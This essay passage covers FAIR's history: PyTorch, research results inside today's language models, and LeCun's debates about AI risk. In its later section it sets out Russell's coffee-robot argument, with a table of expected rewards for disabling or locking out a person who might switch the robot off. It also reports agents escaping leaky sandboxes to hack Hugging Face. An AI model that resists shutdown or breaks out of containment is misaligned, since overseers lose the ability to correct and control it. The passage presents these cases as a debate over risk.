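As models grew, PyTorch had to work across many chips. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters would fill about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes each, far more than one chip can hold, and training needs several times as much memory to store gradients and other running totals. Facebook's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), a PyTorch tool, gives each chip a slice of every layer. When the calculation reaches a layer, the chips send each other their slices, so that each briefly has the whole layer and can run its own share of the training text through it. Each chip then discards the borrowed slices. On the way back through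 the layers, the chips add up their gradients and each updates its own slice. This saves memory but requires heavy traffic between chips. Microsoft had already announced DeepSpeed, a PyTorch add-on that uses much the same method, two weeks after OpenAI's switch.

In September 2022 Zuckerberg gave up formal control of PyTorch when Meta moved it to a new body inside the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software (Meta, *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research*, 2022). The new body's governing board had representatives from Meta, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. By then outsiders had built more than 150,000 projects on PyTorch, and Meta had assigned hundreds of engineers to it. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) reported that automatically testing changes to the code costs more than $1.5 million a month, and that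 Meta is still one of the two largest contributors, along with Amazon.

Meta benefits from other companies' work on PyTorch. Nvidia's engineers have spent years making it fast on Nvidia's chips, and Reuters' *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* (2025) describes Google doing the same for its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google wanted to sell TPUs to customers who already used PyTorch, and Meta wanted cheaper chips and a stronger position in negotiations with Nvidia. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, April 2026) describes the result, which should let developers move an existing PyTorch program to TPUs by changing little more than a setting. Google did this despite having created two frameworks of its own, a sign of how entrenched PyTorch had become.

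### Who uses it now

PyTorch's share depends on what one counts. The PyTorch Foundation (2024), citing the Linux Foundation's annual report, said PyTorch was used in over 70% of AI research implementations. Meta (2025) repeated the 70% and added 63% for "training models". Chintala claimed more than 90% adoption in AI when he left in November 2025. All three figures come from PyTorch's supporters, and the 90% may include people who also use other tools.

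The AI company Hugging Face makes Transformers, a library with more than 400 model designs that developers install over three million times a day. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced that the library would stop supporting TensorFlow and Flax (a neural network library that runs on Google's JAX) and would run only on PyTorch. The library's models would remain compatible with JAX tools.

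Frontier labs are more divided over which framework to use than researchers in general. Meta and OpenAI chose PyTorch as their main framework, while Google, including DeepMind, builds its models with JAX. JAX code is also written in Python, but a program called a compiler analyses the whole calculation and turns it into efficient instructions for the chips. Iyer and Kilaru (2025), in *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX*, name Anthropic, xAI and Apple as companies that use JAX as "one of the tools" for building their largest models. Iyer and Kilaru work for Google and were promoting JAX, but the companies' own disclosures support part of their claim. Lockwood (2025), in *JAX*, notes that Anthropic has disclosed using JAX in the software that runs its models for customers, and that xAI trained Grok-1 with it.

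Some developers may stop using both PyTorch and JAX. In May 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, had almost finished its own training software, written mostly in C, an older and faster language than Python. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reports that he intended to use it to train Grok 5 on 220,000 Nvidia chips. He thought it might run very large jobs more than ten times as fast as JAX, though he made that estimate before the software was finished. A developer that spends billions of dollars on one cluster can afford to write its own software for it, so it needs a general library less than a university does.

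### What would have filled its place?

Without PyTorch, another library would probably have filled most of its role. Chainer already built its graphs as the program ran, and researchers could use it from Python. In Paszke and colleagues' tests on two older image networks, it ran at half PyTorch's speed on AlexNet but slightly faster than PyTorch on ResNet-50, so its design was not inherently slow. With more engineers, Chainer might have taken PyTorch's place. But PyTorch was itself short of money in its early years, so funding can't fully explain why it won.

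Google was also moving in this direction. It introduced JAX in 2018, drawing on Autograd, and in 2019 TensorFlow began to run operations immediately by default. Competition from PyTorch probably sped up TensorFlow's change, so it is not fully independent evidence. Labs also built leading models without PyTorch, which is better evidence. OpenAI wrote GPT-2 in TensorFlow, and Google uses JAX for Gemini.

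People without Google's engineers would have lost more. Reuters reported that customers found TPUs harder to adopt because switching to JAX took extra time and money. Without PyTorch, universities and small companies might have spent a few more years using a clumsy TensorFlow, or divided between several incompatible libraries. Open models would have spread more slowly, because the tools for modifying and running them depend heavily on PyTorch.

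For the largest labs, a delay of months seems more plausible than one of years, though nobody can measure it. The people who made PyTorch possible, and those best placed to replace it, were mostly academics, volunteers and engineers at Facebook, Google and Preferred Networks. OpenAI did much of its later research with PyTorch, whose development had little to do with fear of AGI.

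## Which of the lab's research results are inside today's large models?

FAIR's research supplied smaller parts of large language models, but FAIR did not originate the three ideas they depend on most. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design that nearly all these models use. OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute. OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Better methods have since replaced several of FAIR's contributions.

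Most of the evidence about current models comes from developers who publish their designs, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team in China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less, so outsiders can't tell how many of FAIR's methods their models use.

| FAIR's work | What it does | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gated linear units (2016) | Let a network block or pass parts of a signal | In wide use, in versions from Google |
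| FAISS (2017) | Finds the stored items most similar to a query | In wide use |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (2020) | Gives a model relevant documents before it answers | In wide use, in a simpler form |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | In wide use among open models |
| DINO (2021), Segment Anything (2023) | Turn images into numbers; outline objects | In wide use for images, less so inside language models |
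| CCNet (2019) | Cleans web pages for training | Partly replaced |
| Memory networks (2015), convolutional translation (2017) | Use attention before the transformer | Replaced |
| RoBERTa, BART (2019) | Pretrain a model by having it repair damaged text | Replaced in large models |
| Toolformer (2023) | Trains a model to call a calculator or search engine | Replaced |
| Pluribus (2019), Cicero (2022) | Plan moves in poker and Diplomacy | Influence by people, not method |

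### Cleaning the training text

Much of the text that language models learn from comes through Common Crawl, which regularly publishes snapshots of the web. One 2019 snapshot held about 3 billion pages, many of them copies or junk. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues published a program for cleaning these snapshots in *CCNet* (2019).

The program first removed repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text and included menus and cookie warnings. It treated paragraphs as the same if they differed only in capitals, punctuation or the values of digits. FastText, a classifier from the same lab, then identified each page's language. Finally, the program used a small language model trained only on Wikipedia to measure how predictable each page was, since predictable pages resembled Wikipedia. It sorted the pages in each language into three equal groups by this score.

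One snapshot gave 532 billion tokens of English, which Wenzek and colleagues put at 120 times the training data of BERT, Google's influential 2018 language model. To test their ranking of text by similarity to Wikipedia, they trained a separate model of word meanings on each group and had it solve analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?" The model trained on the group most like Wikipedia answered 77.9% correctly, and the one trained on the group least like it answered 62.0% correctly. But the bottom group also held good writing, such as blog comments and specialist forums, so they kept it and let users choose which groups to use.

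Developers still remove duplicates and identify languages, often with fastText. Classifiers that try to recognise useful text directly have largely replaced the comparison with Wikipedia. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu dataset, for instance, selects pages by a score for educational value. Google researchers were cleaning Common Crawl at the same time as FAIR, so developers would have had a similar method anyway.

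### Attention before the transformer

A transformer works mainly by attention. To process a word, it takes a weighted average of information from other words, giving more weight to the relevant ones. FAIR was using a similar calculation two years before the transformer. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a network that stored each sentence of a short story as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It turned the question into a vector *u* as well and compared it with each stored vector *m* by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It then converted these scores into weights that add up to 1:

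pᵢ = exp(u · mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · mⱼ)

If a story has two sentences that score 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network averaged information from the sentences using these weights, added the result to *u*, and repeated the process with the new *u*. Each pass was called a "hop". Several hops help when an answer depends on more than one fact. If Sam picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops it, finding the apple means connecting the apple to Sam and Sam to the bedroom. On questions that needed two facts, the network's error rate was 62.0% with one hop and 15.6% with two.

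Sukhbaatar and colleagues noted that their work closely resembled an earlier attention-based translation system, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had described in 2014. That system was recurrent, meaning that it processed a sentence one word at a time, with each step depending on the one before. In May 2017, Gehring, Auli and colleagues replaced recurrence with LeCun's convolutions in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, so a GPU could process all the words of a training sentence at once. Every layer that produced the translation had its own attention. Their system translated better than Google's recurrent one and about ten times as fast.

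*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer a month later. The transformer removed the convolutions too and let the words of a sentence attend directly to one another. On a scale that measures overlap with human translations, it scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation, against 25.16 for FAIR's system. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the compute FAIR had used. FAIR's network needed many layers to connect distant words because a convolution covers only a few neighbouring ones, while a transformer can connect any two words in one layer.

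Vaswani and colleagues cited both FAIR papers and tried FAIR's way of marking word order, which worked about as well as their own. The citations show that they knew the work, but not that they needed it. FAIR came close to the transformer, but developers of large models adopted Google's design.

One part of FAIR's convolutional work did survive. Dauphin and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gated linear unit, which computes two results from the same input and multiplies them together:

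GLU(x) = σ(xW + b) ⊗ (xV + c)

The function σ squeezes its result to between 0 and 1, so it works as a gate that blocks the other result when near 0 and lets it through when near 1. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, put these units into transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and tried other gate functions. A version called SwiGLU did particularly well. He had no explanation and jokingly credited "divine benevolence", as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) recalls. Llama and Qwen3 use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses a close relative, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). Shazeer began from Dauphin's formula, so the path from FAIR to current models is unusually clear.

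### Pretraining recipes

Google trained BERT by hiding 15% of the tokens in a passage and having the model predict them. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how much of BERT's performance came from its design and how much from the details of its training. They kept the design but hid different tokens each time a passage came up, dropped a second task in which BERT judged whether two passages belonged together, and trained for longer on more text in bigger batches.

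The table gives scores on two tests. MNLI measures how well a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another, and SQuAD 2.0 measures how well it handles questions about a passage, including some that can't be answered from the passage. The number of training passages is the batch size multiplied by the number of steps.

| Model | Text | Passages processed | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
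| BERT (large) | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, more text and longest run | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 90.2 | 89.4 |

Most of the gain came in the first step, before Liu and colleagues added any text. Their recipe was better than BERT's, but that run also processed about three times as many passages, so some of the gain probably came from more training. Ten times as much text added less than half a point on either test until they also trained for longer. They concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". On GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, RoBERTa scored 88.5 and XLNet, a newer and more complicated rival, scored 88.4. So in July 2019, six months before OpenAI published its scaling laws, FAIR had good evidence that an old design with more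 compute could match a new one.

BART, also from FAIR in 2019, was trained on text that its developers had damaged, for example by deleting words and shuffling sentences. One half of the network read the damaged text and the other half wrote out the original, so BART could both read and write text.

Developers of large chat models have dropped both methods. They train models to predict the next token, as OpenAI did with GPT, because such models can write at any length and handle many tasks from a prompt. RoBERTa and its relatives remain useful for sorting and searching text, where a small, cheap model is often good enough.

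A later idea from FAIR did get into next-token pretraining. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gave a model extra outputs so that it predicted the next several tokens at each position instead of one. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. It could also generate text up to three times as fast by drafting several tokens together and then checking them in a single step.

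DeepSeek used FAIR's multi-token prediction the same year it was published. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its version as "Inspired by Gloeckle et al." FAIR's predictions were independent, but DeepSeek changed the design so that each builds on the one before. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps this version unchanged. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists the Chinese models GLM, MiMo, LongCat and Qwen3-Next as using it too, and *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) adds Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Qi and colleagues had published a similar idea in 2020, but DeepSeek's acknowledgement makes this the best-documented case of a FAIR method inside current large models.

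DeepSeek-V4 also uses a smaller contribution from FAIR. Its layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model normally computes which experts a token should go to, but in the first few layers it uses a fixed rule that depends only on which token it is. Stephen Roller and others at FAIR proposed this method in 2021.

### Looking things up

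Updating the facts in a language model's parameters takes more training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, attached a library to the model. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each into a vector. Their system, RAG, converted a question into a vector too, found the five or ten closest chunks, and passed each to BART along with the question. It then combined the results:

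p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(chunk | question) × p(answer | question, chunk)

Suppose the system gives one chunk a weight of 0.7, and BART gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after reading it. A second chunk has a weight of 0.3 and leads to a probability of 0.2. The right answer's total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Training raises this total, partly by giving more weight to the more helpful chunk, so the search improves without anyone marking which chunk is correct. However, Lewis and colleagues started with a search model already trained on marked examples.

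On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, RAG answered 44.5% correctly. Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 answered 34.5% without looking anything up, though it was more than 25 times the size of the BART model in RAG. But Google's REALM, which also looked things up, had already reached 40.4%, so looking things up accounts for more of the gain over T5 than FAIR's particular way of doing it.

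Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update RAG by changing its library. They listed 82 political offices, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. When the copy of Wikipedia came from the same date as the question, RAG named the right person about 70% of the time. It was right 12% of the time when asked about 2016's leaders with the 2018 copy, and 4% when asked about 2018's leaders with the 2016 copy. So the answers came mostly from the library rather than from BART's memory.

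Comparing a question with all 21 million chunks would take about 16 billion multiplications, as each vector has 768 numbers. RAG avoided this by using FAISS, which Facebook had released in 2017. FAISS saves time by comparing the question with only part of the collection, and can save memory by compressing the vectors, though it sometimes misses the closest match. Companies that sell databases for this kind of search, including Zilliz and Pinecone, either run FAISS or have rewritten its algorithms, according to *The Faiss library* (2024).

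Developers today usually skip the joint training and paste the passages they retrieve into a chat model's prompt. This is giving way to a more flexible method. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a single search before answering with agentic search, in which the model searches, reads, and searches again with a better query. DeepSeek's chatbot uses RAG for quick answers and agentic search in its slower thinking mode.

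### Calling tools

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to use a calculator, a calendar, Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-J a few examples and had it insert tool calls into ordinary web text from CCNet.
2. They ran the calls and collected the results.
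3. They kept a call only if its result made the next words easier to predict than they were with no call, or with a call but no result.
4. They trained GPT-J further on the text with the surviving calls.

If a text reports that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, a calculator call just before "29%" returns 0.29. This makes "29%" easier to predict, so the call stays in the text. Useful calls were rare, and more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand for the calculator.

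On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer got 40.4% right, compared with 14.8% when its tools were switched off and 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3, which is more than 25 times its size. The comparison with GPT-3 is less impressive than it looks, because Schick and colleagues used the original 2020 version, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, and gave it no worked examples. The score without tools is a better baseline for measuring what the tools added. On Natural Questions, Toolformer scored 17.7%, below GPT-3's 22.6%. Schick and colleagues blamed their crude search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a query that had failed.

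Every leading chat model now uses tools, but the idea predates Toolformer. OpenAI had trained a model to browse the web in 2021, and Google's LaMDA had used a calculator, a translator and a search engine by early 2022. OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT only six weeks after Toolformer, too soon for the paper to have prompted them. Toolformer also made at most one call per question and could not pass the output of one tool to another, whereas today's agents make long chains of calls. Developers mostly train these agents by rewarding them for completing whole tasks, so Toolformer's way of filtering calls has little direct use.

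### Images

Meta's account of FAIR's first ten years describes progress in recognising objects, from Faster R-CNN in 2015 to Segment Anything in 2023, though Faster R-CNN was mainly Microsoft's work. Two of its inventors, Kaiming He and Ross Girshick, moved to FAIR and in 2017 helped create Mask R-CNN, which outlines each object it detects. Segment Anything outlines whatever a user points to. FAIR trained it on 11 million images with 1.1 billion outlines, nearly all of which the model had drawn itself during an earlier stage.

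DINO, from 2021, learns to represent images without human labels. Two copies of a network receive different crops of the same picture, and training pushes the first copy's output towards the second's. The second copy's parameters are a running average of the first's. Meta released a third version in August 2025, with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion images.

DINO and Segment Anything are standard tools in computer vision, but they are less common inside chat models. To handle pictures, a chat model needs an encoder that turns them into vectors, and most published designs use a relative of CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 to match pictures with captions. CLIP's vectors relate to language from the start, unlike DINO's. But DeepSeek's model for reading documents, released in October 2025, runs images through Segment Anything's encoder and then CLIP's, and OpenVLA, an open model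 for controlling robots, uses DINO alongside an encoder of the CLIP type.

### Search and planning

FAIR's work on games had its effect mostly through one researcher, Noam Brown. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he built a program that beat professionals at two-player poker. He then joined FAIR and, with his supervisor Tuomas Sandholm, extended the work to six players. Their program, Pluribus, learned a general strategy by playing against copies of itself. During a real hand it also searched a few moves ahead, allowing for each opponent to switch among four styles of play. In 2019 it played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, and won an average of about five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands. This is a strong win rate, though the margin of error was about half as large. Training cost roughly $150 at cloud prices.

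In 2022, Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then all move at once. One part of the program predicted what the other players would do and chose a plan, and a language model pretrained by BART's method wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

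Brown left for OpenAI in 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Some of his influence is documented. When he joined, he said he wanted to generalize the methods from poker and Diplomacy, and OpenAI named him among o1's foundational contributors. He has also said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger.

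The link from Pluribus or Cicero to o1 is only an inference, and the claim that o1 inherited their methods is weak. Pluribus searched through possible moves with an algorithm designed for games. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out useful reasoning, and has not said that o1 searches as Pluribus did. OpenAI's researchers had also been training models to check mathematical working since 2021, and Google's had shown by early 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps. Brown probably brought OpenAI some confidence that extra thinking time would improve results, but the company might well have built reasoning models without him.

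Researchers later moved the other way too. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence division in 2025, was on the same list of o1's foundational contributors.

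## What did LeCun and Zuckerberg say about AI doom, and how good were their arguments?

While FAIR's researchers were doing this work, LeCun was becoming the best-known scientist to argue that AI would not wipe out humanity. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, came to believe that it might. LeCun made his case in articles, debates and many social media posts, usually combining several arguments. Some are much stronger than others, and a few conflict with each other.

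### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on *Scientific American*'s blog network. They argued that people overestimate the chance of an accidental AI takeover because they "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". Intelligence and that drive went together among our ancestors, violent primates whose cleverness helped them win status. But LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence only helps an animal pursue goals that come from natural selection, and that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not evolve. They pointed to orangutans, which are very clever and live mostly alone, and to Asian elephants, whose females cooperate while the males fight over mates. They thought that seeking dominance had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

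This is a good reply to *The Terminator*, but a weaker one to the researchers who worry about AI, because they already agree that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. They worry that almost any goal could cause trouble. A system with a harmless goal is still more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off, and often if it has more money or computing power. Many different goals therefore give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

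Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made this point to LeCun on Facebook soon after the article appeared. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the exchange. In Russell's example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button to disable that person first. Russell said that the robot's best plan must include pressing the button, however small the chance of a shutdown, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

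Suppose the reward is 1 and the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. The robot's expected reward, meaning its average over many attempts, depends on what it does and on what its designers thought to penalise:

| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.99 |
| Disables the person, with no penalty for doing so | 1.00 |
| Disables the person, with a penalty of 0.5 | 0.50 |
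| Locks the person out of the room, which nobody thought to penalise | 1.00 |

The second row shows Russell's argument, which within his example is only arithmetic. The third row shows LeCun's reply. He said he understood the point but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to leave out the safeguards. The fourth row shows the problem with that reply. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there were too many caveats to write them all into the objective, and that companies would have strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

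LeCun also said that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of an errand, but not of an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which another commenter had raised. He said that developers could add new terms to the objective if they saw bad behaviour. But if the change would make the robot worse at its present task, the robot has the same reason to prevent it as to prevent a shutdown. As a last resort, he proposed a second machine built only to neutralise the first, and said it would win every time if it had similar computing resources. He gave no evidence for this beyond the rule that specialised machines beat general ones, and the second machine would also need a safe objective.

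Russell's best evidence came from LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought this unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad effects once they emerged. They disagreed about whether people would always get the chance to correct such mistakes. Bengio, who was trying to mediate, worried that they would not. He wrote that mistakes had been limited and local when agents were weak, but that more powerful agents would do more damage and leave less time to react.

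TurnTrout, the pen name of the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, reviewed the exchange and found confusion on both sides. He thought they should have argued about how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given the real world and the objectives an AI might have. Russell had described one case in which it is. Zador had replied that such cases are rare, because a robot that attacks people risks retaliation. In the table, a retaliation risk above 1% would make the robot leave the person alone. So LeCun and Zador were wrong to think that the lack of a survival instinct settles the matter, but Russell's example doesn't show how often a real AI system would face such a choice.

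### Can engineers make AI safe as they made jets safe?

LeCun argues that engineers will deal with the remaining risk as they go along. In an interview with The Hub (2023), recorded before the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat, he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had invented it to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He said that machines would begin well below human intelligence, and that engineers would improve them step by step in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. If engineers found no way to make such a machine safe, he said, they would not build it, just as people had dropped the promising idea of nuclear-powered cars because it was too dangerous.

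At the debate on 22 June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, which still left 64% of the audience agreeing that AI was an existential threat. The swing is weak evidence of who argued better, because the voting system broke down and the audience had to vote by email afterwards (Karl von Wendt, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 2023). Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too far off to worry about. LeCun accepted that it was coming but thought it about as likely to wipe out humanity as an asteroid, a risk Tegmark estimated at one in 100 million.

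That is extraordinary confidence. In the 2019 exchange, Bengio had guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem. The remaining one-in-a-thousand chance of failure would be 100,000 times Tegmark's figure for the asteroid. The history of jets can't justify such confidence, because engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes. LeCun had said in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings. This method works when people survive each accident and can build the next aircraft differently. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, fears that an accident with superintelligence would not allow another try. If people build it without better alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

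LeCun replies that progress will be gradual, so accidents will happen while the systems are still weak. This may be his best argument. It doesn't require anyone to design a perfect objective in advance, and it fits how AI has developed so far better than the idea of a machine that becomes superintelligent overnight. But it assumes that developers will heed the early accidents, and that the failures of weak systems will resemble those of strong ones.

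In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported LeCun's view that people were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right about the cause, since an OpenAI safety researcher also blamed the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity. But his 2023 argument depended on developers getting their sandboxes right, and a leading developer had got one badly wrong. The agents he described also resemble Russell's coffee robot, which does exactly what its designers asked.

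The incident fits LeCun's expectation that early failures will be limited. Bengio found that summer's events much less reassuring. He said in September that humanity was "losing control" of AI and named autonomous agents as the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The breach alone doesn't establish either man's interpretation. If developers now built better sandboxes and the incidents stopped, that would be strong evidence for LeCun's view.

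LeCun also argued that AI could be used to counter people who misuse it on purpose. He told The Hub that the "good people" would have more powerful AI, because they are more numerous and better funded. Social media companies already used AI to remove terrorist propaganda. His argument assumes that the stronger side can always defend itself. But in 2019 he had argued that people could destroy a superintelligent machine, pointing out that a virus can kill a human being despite being far less intelligent. The same example shows why having better AI may not be enough to stop an attacker.

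### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's third argument is about language models, the kind of AI that companies are building. A language model chooses its next token without first predicting how its actions will affect the world. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun called this "a very bad way to produce an action" and said it might be dangerous. In March 2026 he told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence (Knees and Holtermann, 2026, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*). His new company had just raised €890 million to pursue an alternative.

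The alternative is a world model, which predicts how its surroundings would change if a machine took a particular action. The machine can try out several plans inside the model, compare the predicted results with its objective, and carry out the best one. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the next video frame rather than every pixel, which leaves out details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. For safety, he proposes adding guardrails, conditions that every plan must meet before the machine acts.

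LeCun's best evidence is the gap between AI's intellectual and physical abilities. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots still struggled with chores that a ten-year-old does without training, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ's *Turing Award Winner Yann LeCun: AI's Next Breakthrough Will Come from World Models* (2026). Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. It is a real weakness in current AI, and LeCun deserves credit for pressing the point while much of the industry was investing in text models.

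His forecasts about language models have done worse. In the interview with The Hub he bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that could reason and plan. That bet runs until June 2028, but the strongest AI systems at the end of 2026 are still language models with further training. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said at a 2025 event that language models used a fixed amount of computation on each response and could not think at length about hard problems. This was already out of date, because OpenAI's o1 had been thinking at length about hard problems since September 2024.

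Results in 2026 went further. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Tasks that long require some planning, whatever goes on inside the model.

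LeCun has partly conceded this. According to Park Ji-eun's article for the Korean site iNews24, *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (2026), he said in Seoul that today's AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He can reasonably reply that a computer can check a proof or a program, which lets developers train a model by trial and error, and that few other fields offer such a clear signal. But the exception is a large one, because AI research is largely writing software and running experiments, so these are the skills a model would need to help build its successor. A model could also break into a company's computers without physical skills such as loading a dishwasher.

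Even if LeCun is right about language models, this argument does little to rule out catastrophe. According to Digital Watch, he thought human-level AI was possible within five to ten years by a different route, which would change the system people had to worry about and perhaps delay the problem. He also told The Hub that language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and that scaling them up to human level, which he did not think possible, would produce unsafe systems. His calm therefore depends partly on that forecast, and someone who accepted his view of their safety but not his forecast would have good reason to be alarmed. By October 2026 he had softened his claim that they were intrinsically unsafe, saying in Seoul that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

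Russell's objection also applies more directly to LeCun's remedy than to a chatbot, because a machine that searches for the plan that best meets an objective is more like the coffee robot. Such a machine might be safer in one way, since engineers could inspect its objective and add guardrails directly, but the guardrails would cover only the harms that engineers had thought of and that the world model could predict. LeCun admitted in 2023 that he hadn't built such a system and so did not know whether it would work.

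### Does talk of doom do harm?

In October 2023 LeCun also accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulation that would leave a few companies in control of AI, and said that scaring the public about extinction helped their lobbying. Rules written for dangerous AI can be expensive to follow, and a requirement to keep control of a model after release could make open weights impossible. So a company that sells access to a closed model might gain from rules that hurt its open competitors.

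In May 2026 LeCun also said that executives' warnings about mass job losses were making high school students depressed (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). In the interview with Forlini, published on 1 October, he said that Amodei and Altman were frightening the public and running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He called effective altruism "super toxic" and said that its followers inside the labs suffered from paranoia. He also called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy". Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, though he and several other Anthropic founders have attended the movement's events.

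These complaints don't fit together easily. If Amodei is deluded, he believes what he says, and if his warnings are terrible marketing, they are an odd way to help his company. Some people who give warnings could be deluded and others self-interested, or a sincere warning could happen to benefit the person who gives it. The commercial argument also applies to LeCun, who worked for a company that gained from open models and faced regulation if governments took the warnings seriously. But Bengio and Russell sell no frontier model, and Bengio runs a nonprofit that works on safer AI.

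The harm to the public is probably real, at least for some people. Forlini notes that staff at several labs and at the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because of their fears. But an upsetting warning can still be true, so LeCun's point bears on how executives should talk about extinction but gives no reason to think it unlikely.

### Zuckerberg's case

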